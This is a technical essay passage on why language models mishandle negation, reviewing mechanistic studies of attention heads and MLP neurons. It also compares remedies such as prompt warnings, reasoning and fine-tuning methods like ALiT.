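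Size predicts performance much less well across model families than within one. Llama 3.1 8B changed only 28.9% of its answers, a smaller share than the smallest Gemma did. Even within one family, models of different sizes may differ in their training, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

The older failure, in which a model answers as if the negation were absent, can also go unnoticed in ordinary exams. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a physics question about where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models were on average most confident in the option that would be right without the "doesn't", and least confident in the correct one. A low score on such a question is therefore weak evidence of how much physics a model knows.

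### Learning a negation and reading one

Models can mishandle negation in their training text as well as in prompts, and learn the wrong thing from it. *Negation Neglect* (2026) reports that after models were trained on documents that flagged a claim as false, the rate at which they treated the claim as true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%.

Training rewards a model for predicting each word of a document, including the words of a claim labeled false in the document. The model can therefore become better at producing the claim without linking it to the warning that it is false.

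A pair of questions can distinguish this failure from the kind discussed so far. Suppose training on a denial has taught a model that lions live in the ocean.

| Failure | "Where do lions live?" | "Where do lions not live?" |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not learn the negation in training | The ocean | Possibly the savanna |
| The model does not apply the negation in the question | The savanna | The savanna |

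The first model may apply the "not" correctly but has the underlying fact wrong, so in the formula its a is low and its u may be high. The second model has the fact right but fails to apply the negation. A tester who looked only at the negated question could not tell the two apart.

This matters for the training-text hypothesis, because the obvious remedy for missing negative facts is to add them to the training text. That could backfire if a model mainly learns from "Lions do not live in the ocean" to associate lions with the ocean. The GPT-2 experiment does not rule this out, since "not" was present in both the training text and the test. The danger is probably small for lions, because so much other text places them on land. It should be greater for obscure claims that appear in the training text mainly as denials.

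To tell whether a model's false belief comes from misreading a denial or from failing to learn it in training, a tester can put the document containing the denial in the prompt and ask whether the claim is true. If the model rejects the claim with the document in the prompt but accepts it after training on the same document, it can interpret the negation but failed to learn it in training.

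## What happens inside the model when it reads "not"

When a model answers "Madrid" to the question of what is not the capital of Spain, we can't tell from the answer alone whether the "not" had no effect or too small an effect. With open models, researchers can examine the computation, as Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues did in two 2026 studies. Both groups found that "not" usually changes the computation in the right direction, even when the answer is wrong. They disagree about how a model finds a different answer when it gets the question right.

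### Attention heads, MLP layers and patching

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), each of which adds something to every vector. The model computes the logits for the next token from the last token's final vector, so the word "not" can affect the answer only if its influence reaches that vector.

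Attention heads carry information from one token to another. Each layer has many heads, and for each token a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones. If a head puts 36% of its attention on "Spain" when processing the last token of "What is the capital of Spain?", it adds information from "Spain" to the last token's vector with a weight of 0.36.

MLP layers then process each token's vector separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) showed that each layer's output is a sum of many small updates, each of which raises the scores of certain words. People can often recognise what the words raised by a single update have in common.

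To find out which parts of a model affect its answer, researchers use activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the output of one part, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces that part's output with the saved one. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", the part carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. To study negation, researchers use two prompts that differ in the word "not".

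A cruder method, ablation, disables the part. It can make a head look less important than it is, because other heads sometimes take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss. They also warn that patching results hold only for the kind of prompt tested, which matters a good deal for the disagreement between the two studies.

### How the logits can shift and the answer stay wrong

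Zhou and colleagues used 648 pairs of prompts, made by putting 162 questions into four templates. One template gives "An animal that is not an amphibian is", and the affirmative version replaces "not" with "indeed". Because the subjects include animals, foods, furniture and jobs, the prompts are closer to commonsense questions than most of the other 2026 evidence, although some concern geography or software.

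Each pair comes with one correct answer to the affirmative prompt, such as "frog", and one to the negated prompt, such as "dog". A model counts as correct if it gives the right one of the two a higher logit, so guessing would score 50%. They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "not" moves the logits towards the negated answer:

Δ(negated prompt; dog, frog) > Δ(affirmative prompt; dog, frog)

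where Δ is again the logit of the first answer minus the logit of the second.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.2% on the affirmative prompts and 50.5% on the negated ones, but its sensitivity was 97.4%. The invented logits below show how these figures can occur together.

| Prompt | Affirmative answer | Negated answer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | frog: 12 | dog: 5 | −7 |
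| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | frog: 10 | dog: 8 | −2 |
| A piece of furniture that is indeed a seat is a | chair: 8 | table: 6 | −2 |
| A piece of furniture that is not a seat is a | chair: 6 | table: 9 | +3 |

Adding "not" moves Δ by 5 in both pairs. That changes the answer about furniture, where the affirmative answer led by only 2, but not the answer about animals, where it led by 7. A model that behaved like this on every prompt would have a sensitivity of 100% and an accuracy of 50% on the negated prompts.

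Sensitivity counts a shift of 0.01 logits the same as a shift of 5, so the 97.4% figure shows the direction of the effect but not its strength. Some of the shift may also come from "indeed", which could strengthen the affirmative answer. But the shift is not just noise. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the answers with random words and repeated the calculation 500 times, the average shift was always smaller than it was for the real answers.

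The formula from the previous section roughly estimates how often the shift was large enough. With knowledge at 0.952 and accuracy on negated prompts at 0.505, the probability u of applying the negation is about 0.51. Llama was sensitive to the "not" almost every time but, by this estimate, applied it successfully on only about half of the prompts.

### Heads that keep promoting the affirmative answer

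Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention heads in the later layers were counteracting the negation. To test this, they let the heads from a chosen layer onward attend only to the current token and the first token. The first token only marks the beginning of the text, so the heads could no longer bring in information from the rest of the prompt. This restriction disrupts the heads fairly little, because the last token already gave these two tokens 64% to 80% of its attention, depending on the model.

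They tried each layer as the starting point. The last two columns show the best result for each model.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy | Negated accuracy, late attention disabled | Disabled from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 97.4% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 95.1% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 97.8% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |
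| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 97.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 95.2% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 96.0% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |

Accuracy on the affirmative prompts had almost reached its normal level by the best layer, so it fell only slightly without late attention. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some late heads take a shortcut by promoting answers associated with "amphibian" whether or not the prompt contains "not".

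The gains are probably a little too high, because Zhou and colleagues picked the best layer using the same prompts they report scores on, rather than fixing it in advance. Still, all six models gained between 8 and 21 points, which is hard to explain by a lucky choice of layer. The intervention also didn't just make the answers more random, since that would have moved the scores towards 50%.

Even at the best layer, Llama ranked the wrong answer above the right one on 32.2% of the negated prompts, down from 49.5%. Disabling late attention therefore removed about a third of the errors. The rest must have another cause or come from shortcut heads in earlier layers that this method left active.

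A second test skipped the later layers entirely and computed the logits from an intermediate vector, a technique called the logit lens. This raised Llama's accuracy only to 53.6%. The gain may have been so much smaller because skipping the layers also removes their MLPs, and Zhou and colleagues later found that some of these MLPs promote correct negated answers.

To see when the bias arises, they tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then rose again and levelled off. A model that was guessing would have stayed near 50%, so the fall indicates a systematic preference for the affirmative answer. The model was already sensitive to negation early in training.

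Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the shortcut heads formed early in training. The curve fits that account, but the formula predicts the same shape for any model that learns facts before it learns to apply "not" reliably. They measured only accuracy and sensitivity at these checkpoints. Disabling late attention in the early checkpoints would be a better test, because accuracy should recover if shortcut heads caused the fall.

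### Building a representation of "not Y"

In the same study, Zhou and colleagues compared two hypotheses about how the model processes prompts of the form "X that is not Y is" when negation works. In the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the scores of everything related to X and then lowers the scores of whatever is Y. In the construction hypothesis, it first combines "not" and Y into a new representation, which then raises the scores of suitable answers. For "not a gas", that representation would favour solids and liquids.

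Suppression was a reasonable guess because earlier work had found attention heads that lower the scores of words they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined two such heads in GPT-2 Small. Zhou and colleagues found evidence for both suppression and construction but concluded that construction contributes more. Their account for Llama 3.1 8B has three steps.

1. In the early layers, attention brings information about "not" to the position of Y. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector at Y whether the prompt was negated.
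2. Around layer 14, attention heads carry a representation of "not Y" to the last position. Disabling attention in this region made accuracy on negated prompts drop sharply, whereas disabling it around layer 17 improved accuracy.
3. MLP layers, roughly from 17 to 25, turn this representation into specific answers.

The classifier's success in step 1 is weak evidence by itself, since a vector can contain information the model never uses. Step 2 has better support because disabling the heads changed the answers. To see what these heads contributed, Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention outputs. After "not in Asia", the outputs promoted "America", and after "not located near the ocean", they promoted "inland".

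They then had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, check the ten most promoted words in each of layers 10 to 18. It found at least one word related to "not Y" for more than 80% of the prompts. For more than 30% of the prompts, it found words related to Y among those whose scores the same outputs lowered most. After "not in Europe", for instance, these included "Europeans".

The comparison between 80% and 30% probably exaggerates the role of construction. Far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so a search for words that fit the negated phrase will succeed more often. The annotator also had up to 90 words per prompt to choose from, and its instructions gave "Remaining" as an acceptable match for "not biodegradable". Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the annotator would find words matching the negated phrase for the affirmative prompts, which would have shown how many matches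 to expect by chance.

Their evidence for step 3 is weaker. They split the MLP outputs into simpler components and inspected about 50 components for each of about 20 prompts. Across eight of these prompts, they found 13 components that promoted suitable answers. One promoted "Windows" after a prompt about operating systems that are not open source. On the other prompts, the components were uninterpretable or the method failed to capture what the MLP was doing.

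### Weakened retrieval and a stock alternative

Yoon and colleagues analysed four models trained to follow instructions, mainly Gemma 3 12B, using prompts from the factual, logical and visual questions described earlier. To learn how negation works, they first looked only at cases where the model replaced its original answer with another of the right kind, such as "Paris" instead of "Madrid".

They measured each intervention by how far it undid the effect of the "not". Let g be the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the original answer. Then

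shift = (g_negated − g_patched) / (g_negated − g_original)

Suppose g is −6 for the original question and +4 for the negated one, a difference of 10. If patching one part of the model lowers the +4 to +2, the shift is 2/10, or 20%. A shift of 100% would mean the model's preference is the same as if the question had no "not".

Patching showed that "not" influences the last token mainly through the words that name the category, such as "the capital of". The direct path from "not" to the last token produced a shift of only 1.3%. The path from "not" to the category words produced a shift of 15.1% in layers 8 to 11, and the path from those words to the last token produced 21.9% in layers 22 to 25. This resembles the first two steps that Zhou and colleagues describe, in which "not" first joins the words it modifies.

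Adding "not" changed the vector at the last token in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Yoon and colleagues call this direction the negation signal. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the changes for individual questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean change, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting the mean change from the vector restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

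The signal was much less clear in other models. Subtracting it at layer 24 produced a shift of 24.6% in Gemma 3 12B but almost none in Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3.5 9B. In a later test on factual questions, subtracting it at earlier layers produced a shift of 21.0% in Llama (layer 14) and 5.0% in Qwen (layer 16). So Llama appears to have a similar signal earlier in the network, but the evidence for Qwen remains weak.

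Yoon and colleagues then looked for the parts that respond to the signal and found three kinds of change:

- Some attention heads pay less attention to the words that identify the original answer, such as "Spain". Yoon and colleagues interpret this as weaker retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads pay more attention to the words that name the category, which supports cities in general.
- Certain neurons, the individual units of the MLP layers, promote particular answers in the category, such as "Paris".

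The neurons tended to promote the same few answers regardless of the original answer. This explains the earlier finding that models repeat the original answer, which they should avoid, more often when it is also their most frequent reply to negated questions.

The next table shows what happened when Yoon and colleagues set selected parts of Gemma 3 12B to the values they would have had without the "not".

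| Parts restored | Shift back towards the original answer | Same number of random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Five attention heads | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Both | 35.2% | 2.2% |

An effect of 24.7% is impressive for 256 neurons out of the 353,280 that Yoon and colleagues searched. But restoring both sets undid only about a third of the effect of the "not", so much of the mechanism must lie elsewhere, perhaps spread over many parts that each contribute a little.

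The three roles also overlap more than the list suggests. Head 8 in layer 25 is one of the heads said to support the category as a whole. When Yoon and colleagues removed its output, the log-probability of the original answer rose by 1.47 and that of the alternative fell by 0.49, so this head also works against the original answer. Doubling the effect of "not" on the 256 neurons lowered the original answer's log-probability by 8.26 and the alternative's by 1.06, so although these neurons favor certain alternatives, they evidently also do a lot of suppressing.

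### What differs when the model repeats its answer

Yoon and colleagues next compared successes with failures on 400 factual questions, most of them asked in several wordings. They give the most detail on attention head 13 in layer 31 of Gemma 3 12B. The figures are the share of that head's attention that went to words such as "Spain".

| Outcome | Original question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
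| The model changed its answer | 36.3% | 8.6% |
| The model repeated its answer | 38.1% | 17.2% |

The "not" reduced this attention in both groups, but by less when the model went on to repeat itself. The subject of the question cannot account for this difference. For 150 questions, the model succeeded with one wording and failed with another, and the head's attention was 8.5% in the successful wordings and 16.2% in the others.

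This is only a correlation, and the attention heads had only a small effect in the causal test. Yoon and colleagues took 606 pairs in which the model had repeated its answer and strengthened the changes that "not" normally causes. Removing what five heads contributed from words such as "Spain" left 94.9% of the answers unchanged. Doubling the effect on the 256 neurons left 58.6% unchanged, and doing both left 57.6%. Backup heads may have hidden part of the attention heads' effect, but the neurons look far more important. The test also measured only whether the model dropped its original answer, so it does not show how many of the new answers were good.

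The other three models gave similar results. With both interventions, they still repeated between 54.3% and 66.7% of their answers.

Models repeat confident answers more often, but stronger retrieval of the original answer by the heads does not seem to explain this. Yoon and colleagues measured how much the paths from words such as "Spain" supported the original answer when the question had no "not". In three of the four models, this support did not differ reliably between successes and failures, and in Gemma 3 4B it was lower in failures. The extra confidence must therefore come from elsewhere in the network.

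### Construction or suppression

Both studies found that models suppress the old answer and promote a new one, but they differ on whether the new answer depends on what the question excludes. Zhou and colleagues say it does, since "not a gas" leads to "solid" and "not in Asia" leads to "America". Yoon and colleagues say the model mostly falls back on a favoured member of the category.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
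|---|---|---|
| Typical prompt | An animal that is not an amphibian is a | What is not the capital of Spain? |
| What "not" excludes | A whole class or property | Usually a single answer |
| Main models | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, without instruction tuning | Gemma 3 12B, with instruction tuning |
| Source of the new answer | A representation of "not Y" | A favoured answer in the same category |
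| Explanation of errors | Late heads promote the affirmative answer | The correction is too weak, or the favoured answer is the one to avoid |

The difference in prompts could well explain the disagreement. "Not a gas" and "not near the ocean" have obvious positive counterparts, but "not the capital of Spain" has none, because it could describe any other city in the world. A model has little to construct in that case, and a stock answer such as "Paris" is correct.

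*How Language Models Compute Negation* studied factual prompts in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 and found, much as Yoon and colleagues did, that the negation first combines with the words for the relation, and later layers then reduce attention to the subject. Results can depend heavily on the choice of sentences. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) disabled a few heads in GPT-2 Small. By their measure, this weakened the model's sensitivity to negation on their own template sentences but slightly strengthened it on an outside data set.

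But the studies also used different models and methods, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of patching method and measure can change how results are interpreted. Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies, though in different versions, so it would be a good choice for a direct comparison. A researcher could give it "A city that is not in Spain is" and "A city that is not the capital of Spain is", then repeat both prompts with other countries. If the prompts explain the disagreement, the words promoted in the middle layers should vary with the country in the first prompt and stay much the same in the second.

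Commonsense questions probably include both kinds of negation, those with a natural opposite and those without. Asked what PersonY does not feel after a compliment, a model could construct an opposite such as "insulted". A location has no opposite, so a model asked where bread is not located seems more likely to give a stock answer. Neither study tested such questions, so this is a guess.

The two explanations of errors may also describe the same heads. Zhou and colleagues describe late heads that add support for the affirmative answer despite the "not". Yoon and colleagues describe heads that normally retrieve that answer and retrieve it less, though not always much less, when the question is negated. The different effects of disabling the heads do not rule this out, because Zhou and colleagues disabled every head in the last 16 layers of Llama, whereas Yoon and colleagues removed only part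 of the output of five heads.

### Whether the ability is absent or overridden

Zhou and colleagues say that models contain a mechanism that handles negation correctly, but that a competing shortcut hides it. Yoon and colleagues say the mechanism itself is active but often too weak. Both accounts imply that models have some ability to handle negation.

The evidence fits better with a partial ability to process negation, often outweighed by a strongly supported answer, than with a fully working ability that the shortcut overrides. If the ability fully worked, disabling the shortcut should bring Llama's accuracy on negated prompts close to the 95.2% it scored on affirmative ones. Accuracy reached 67.8%, with only two answers to choose from.

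Competition of this kind also seems to occur when a prompt forbids a word. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models instructions such as "do not mention" followed by a word, and the word often became more likely afterwards. Early layers tended to lower its probability, while some heads in the middle layers raised it. However, the comparison prompts left out the whole instruction, including the word, so the word's appearance in the prompt may have made it more likely, with or without the "do not".

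Some parts of a model's ability to process negation may be more developed than others. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-J 6B and Qwen3 4B ten solved examples of a task and extracted a vector that summarised the task. They then added the vector to a new prompt without examples. When the task was to find the negation word in a sentence, this restored 80% to 90% of the answers that the models had got right with examples. When the task was to find which words the negation applies to, it restored at most about half. That second task usually requires a longer answer, which may be part of the difficulty. Short questions such as "Where do lions not live?" are much less demanding.

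All of this comes from fairly small open models, with at most 12 billion parameters in the two main studies. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues tested a larger one, Gemma 2 27B, using invented words so that it could not rely on facts or associations. They found a small set of features in layer 10 that responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-" alike. By manipulating these features, they could reverse whether the model treated a statement as negated. GPT-2 Small performed almost at random on their logical tasks. These results suggest that larger models can represent negation in a general way, but invented words also remove the familiar answers that cause errors in ordinary questions.

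Both main studies also used explicit negation and had the model answer without reasoning first. A model that reasons might first write that lions live in the savanna and then look for a different place, with "savanna" already in the text as an answer to avoid. The attention patterns that Yoon and colleagues measured could be quite different at that point, but neither study examined this case.

For commonsense questions, a tester with access to a model's logits can at least check whether the model fails because "not" has no effect or because its effect is too small. The tester records Δ for "ocean" and "savanna" after three prompts: "Where do lions live?", "Where do lions really live?" and "Where do lions not live?" The prompt with "really" measures how much Δ changes when the added word doesn't alter the correct answer. If "not" moves Δ no further than "really" does, the negation had no detectable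 effect on these two answers. If "not" moves Δ well towards "ocean" but "savanna" still has the higher logit, the model responded to the negation, but not strongly enough.

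## Reducing the errors by prompting and training

Changing the prompt, switching on reasoning and training the model further can all reduce errors on negated questions. Any user can change the prompt, and many can switch on reasoning, but further training requires access to the model's weights. A remedy can also raise the score by making the model give a different answer whenever a question contains "not", so testers need to examine the new answers as well as the score.

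### Warnings and personas

The simplest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to look out for negation. Barreto and Jana (2025, *This is not a Disimprovement*) tried two such warnings on about 90,000 of the true-or-false sentences that García-Ferrero and colleagues generated. One warned of negation and of "distractors", meaning sentences that make no sense. The other listed the words "not", "no" and "never". Barreto and Jana also tried two personas, telling the model it was a linguistic expert or an expert in analysing negation. The table gives accuracy on all the sentences.

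| Model | Plain question | Distractor warning | Word-list warning | Linguist persona | Negation-expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 2B | 57.8% | 60.9% | 60.3% | 60.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.9% | 68.6% | 66.3% | 64.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 53.6% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% | 50.7% |
| Flan-T5 Base | 50.8% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 50.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 49.7% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 50.2% |

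Only Granite gained from all four additions, and its best gain was about three points. All four lowered Qwen1.5's score, and both personas lowered Qwen2.5's. The last two models did no better than guessing with any prompt.

Barreto and Jana also report that the word-list warning raised Granite's score on "distractor negation" from 7.2% to 32.4%, a gain of 25 points. If this subset consists of negated sentences with a swapped-in word, such as "Bills are never part of human bodies", the right answer is always "true". A warning that only made the model say "true" more often would then raise this score and lower others. Qwen1.5's results fit this explanation, since the same warning raised its score on the subset from 4.4% to 16.6% but lowered its overall accuracy by 3.6 points. Separate scores for true and false negated sentences would show whether this happened.

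The warnings do not seem to work by increasing the models' attention to the "not". Barreto and Jana added up each model's attention to the last negation word in the input. In Qwen2.5, the word-list warning raised this total by a third, yet accuracy fell slightly. The distractor warning lowered the total in both Qwen2.5 and Granite but gave both models their best accuracy.

The order of the prompt affected scores about as much as the warning itself. Swapping the distractor warning and the question lowered Qwen1.5 1.8B's score from 53.0% to 50.6% but raised the 7B version's from 60.4% to 62.6%. Flan-T5's score hardly changed, which Barreto and Jana attribute to how it represents word positions. But Flan-T5 scored 50% in either order, so its score had little room to fall, and GPT-2, which represents positions differently, was nearly as stable. Barreto and Jana give no reordering results for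 Granite or Qwen2.5, the two models that the warnings helped.

A warning adds only a few tokens to the prompt, so it is worth trying, in both orders and alongside a neutral sentence such as "Read the statement carefully". If the neutral sentence helps as much, the improvement did not come from mentioning negation. The evidence that warnings help current models is weak, because all five models tested were small and had to answer immediately.

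### Answering the affirmative question first

A more promising prompt has the model answer the affirmative question before the negated one. To answer "Where do lions not live?" directly, a model has to recall the savanna, reject it and find another place, all while computing the first token. Both Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues found that the "not" often fails to override the affirmative answer at this point. Writing the affirmative answer first separates recalling the savanna from rejecting it and finding another place.

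Yoon and colleagues argue that people use the original answer to work out what to exclude, whereas models mostly just suppress it. Writing that answer out may therefore also help by giving the model something explicit to exclude, though this explanation is still a guess.

The model may simply repeat what it has just written. Truong and colleagues saw more wrong completions when the affirmative sentence came first in the prompt. The prompt therefore needs a separate step that applies the negation, as in the five-step prompt that Rezaei and Reformat used to raise GPT-3's score on negated questions.

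For commonsense questions, the model should list several affirmative answers, because if it excludes only "savanna", it could still answer "grassland". A prompt could say: "List the usual answers to this question without the 'not'. Then give an answer of the same kind that would be wrong for that question." This makes replies longer, and a mistake in the list can carry over into the final answer. The tester should also give the same instructions with some affirmative questions and count how often the model treats those as negated.

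Another approach is to remove the negation. *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding* (2024) reports that adding automatically generated paraphrases that contain no negation improved results on CondaQA, the reading test built around negated passages, and on five other tasks. This suits phrases such as "not asleep", which can become "awake". It is less useful for "Where do lions not live?", which has no such paraphrase.

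### Switching reasoning on

A reasoning model may work through these steps without being told to. The clearest evidence is still Kim and colleagues' Qwen2.5 comparison, in which training the model to reason cut its share of repeated answers by more than half. Results for newer models are less direct.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, gave 23 models 14 ethical dilemmas. They worded the proposal in each dilemma in four ways, including "They should rob the store" and "They should not rob the store", and collected 30 replies to each wording. After converting every reply into a verdict for or against the action, they calculated

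instability = highest endorsement rate − lowest endorsement rate

across the four wordings. A model that endorsed the robbery in 20% of its replies to one wording and 70% of its replies to another would score at least 0.5.

Grok 4.1 Fast's instability score averaged 0.48 without reasoning and 0.23 with it. The score fell from 0.50 to 0 on education dilemmas but rose from 0 to 0.57 on war dilemmas. For Kimi K2, averaging the published scores by topic gives 0.39 for the ordinary version and 0.32 for the reasoning version, but the score on legal dilemmas rose from 0.05 to 0.40.

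Elkins and Chun caution that two versions of a model may differ in more than reasoning. Their prompt told every model to think through the ethical considerations first, so the ordinary versions may have reasoned a little too. A consistent model can still fail at other kinds of negation. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had an average instability of 0.00, but it did poorly on the NEITHER/NOR commonsense questions, where it had to reply at once.

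The CondaQA scores that Wang and colleagues report provide very little evidence about whether reasoning helps or hurts, because the models received different prompts. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 65.3%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4o and 77.5% for Llama 3.1 70B. But o1 received no solved examples, while the other two received four, which showed them what form the answers should take. On the study's four other benchmarks, o1 beat Llama 3.1 70B every time, still without examples. A fair test would use one model with identical prompts and change only the reasoning setting.

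Training a model to reason may not help if its reasoning is turned off when it answers. Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever they could, and DeepSeek-R1 32B then answered "yes" to 98% of the questions negated with "incorrect" or "invalid". They did not test the model with reasoning on, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

Reasoning has not removed the problem in every case. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that all the models it tested, including the best then available, had trouble with basic concepts involving negation. Longer explanations did not indicate more careful work. When DeepSeek-V3 described errors in proofs, its correct descriptions averaged 281 characters, while those with one particular kind of mistake averaged 424.

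Reasoning takes time and tokens, but it requires no new data and is easy to test. For a user who cannot train the model, it is probably the first thing to try, together with a prompt that asks for the affirmative answers.

### Training on negated triples

Wang and colleagues trained models on commonsense triples with added negations. They used Llama 3.1 70B to insert "not" into the head, the tail or both, which gave them more than two million triples. Their judge model then labelled each one valid, invalid or ambiguous.

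They did not train on all of these. From the triples based on ATOMIC, they kept those that matched one of four patterns:

| Original triple | Head negated | Tail negated |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| Invalid | Invalid | Valid |

In every pattern, one negation changes whether the statement is plausible and the other does not. For example, "If PersonX takes the bus to work, PersonX wants to arrive on time" remains plausible if PersonX does not take the bus, but not if PersonX wants to not arrive on time. A model that reversed its answer at every "not" would get one of the two negated versions wrong, as would one that ignored every "not".

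The rule excludes simple cases such as "If PersonX is hungry, PersonX wants to eat", because negating either part makes the statement implausible. The second pattern requires both a statement and its tail-negated version to be valid. This should almost never happen if "valid" means always agreeing with common sense, so many of the triples that match this pattern are probably mislabelled. Wang and colleagues do not report how many triples matched each pattern.

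The final training set had 89,000 triples based on ATOMIC and 76,000 based on ANION. The model learned to predict whether each triple was valid. As controls, the researchers trained the same models on the existing triples without the added negations, and on the negated triples with random labels.

| Model and training data | CondaQA accuracy | CondaQA group consistency | RTE with negation | NevIR |
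|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 68.7% | 31.5% | 60.0% | 30.6% |
| Existing triples | 67.6% | 27.5% | 65.3% | 37.9% |
| Negated triples | 71.5% | 33.5% | 81.3% | 38.2% |
| Negated triples, random labels | 67.1% | Not reported | 70.8% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2 7B, no extra training | 65.1% | 24.9% | 71.7% | 29.8% |
| Existing triples | 64.1% | 22.8% | 78.3% | 33.8% |
| Negated triples | 66.6% | 28.7% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
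| Negated triples, random labels | 65.2% | Not reported | 76.1% | 12.0% |

RTE tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. In NevIR, a model has to match two opposite queries to two nearly identical documents, and guessing gets both right a quarter of the time.

The random labels, used as a control, produced about half of Llama's gain on RTE, although they contained no information about which triples were valid. That part of the gain may come from practice at choosing between two labels. On CondaQA and NevIR, Llama improved with the judge's labels but got worse with random ones, which is better evidence that the content of the triples mattered.

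For Qwen2, Wang and colleagues highlight a larger rise on CondaQA, from 65.1% to 69.7%, which came from training on the ATOMIC-based triples alone. Adding the ANION-based triples lowered the score to 66.6%. They tried three training sets and reported the one that scored best on the test itself, so the 4.6-point gain is probably somewhat inflated. Llama's scores varied less, from 70.6% to 71.5%, but its group consistency rose by only two points.

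The training sets added only "not", but accuracy also improved on some other forms of negation. Llama's accuracy rose by 6.5 points on CondaQA items with words such as "not" and "never", by 5.9 points on those with prefixes or suffixes such as "un-" and "-less", and by only 1.8 points on those with words such as "lack" and "prevent". These figures need some caution because the scores by type average 64.9% before training and 70.0% after, whereas the main results give 68.7% and 71.5%.

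Training took about four hours per model on one Nvidia H100 chip, not counting the time spent generating and labelling the triples. Training did little harm to ordinary commonsense ability. On CommonsenseQA, Llama rose from 71.8% to 72.7% and Qwen2 fell from 80.7% to 79.5%. But none of the five benchmarks includes an open question such as "What does PersonX not want to do?", so the method's effect on negated commonsense questions remains untested, even though it uses commonsense data.

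### Strengthening the model's own correction

Yoon and colleagues started from their finding that the "not" often changes the logits in the right direction but by too little. Their method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), takes the change that the model already makes and trains the model to make it larger. The target logits are

target = original + β × (negated − original)

where "original" and "negated" are the logits for the first token of the answer to each question. If β is 1, the target is what the model already produces for the negated question. A larger β extends the change further in the same direction.

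Suppose a model produces these invented logits for "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?"

| Token | Original | Negated | Change | Target with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 9 | 8 | −1 | 6 |
| Paris | 6 | 7 | +1 | 9 |
| Rome | 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 | 6.5 |
| chair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "not" helps Paris, but Madrid still leads by 1. ALiT first measures the model's confidence as the gap between the two highest original logits, here 9 − 6 = 3. It then chooses the smallest β that puts some other token ahead of Madrid by at least that gap. Paris leads Madrid by (6 + β) − (9 − β), or 2β − 3, which equals 3 when β is 3. In the resulting target, Paris has a probability of about 88% and Madrid about 4%. The probability of "chair" stays negligible because the "not" didn't promote it.

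If Madrid's original logit were 13 and the changes were the same, the gap would be 7 and β would have to be 7. Confident answers therefore get a stronger correction, which matters because models repeat these answers most often.

Training then minimises

loss = D(model's probabilities, target probabilities) + 4 × drift on original questions

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of p × log(p / q) over all tokens, where p is the model's probability for a token and q is the target probability. The drift term uses the same kind of divergence to keep the model's answers to affirmative questions close to what they were.

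The method caps β at 20 and leaves the target unchanged if the "not" has no effect, or none that could produce the required lead. It can therefore only strengthen a weak correction that the model already makes. It also trains only the first token, so it cannot separate answers that begin with the same token, as "San Juan" and "San Salvador" might.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 question pairs from PopQA, one of their six sources, and compared ALiT with three established methods:

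- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to give an answer borrowed from another question of the same kind, such as another country's capital.
- Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of the original answer without supplying a replacement.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the model to prefer the borrowed answer over the original one.

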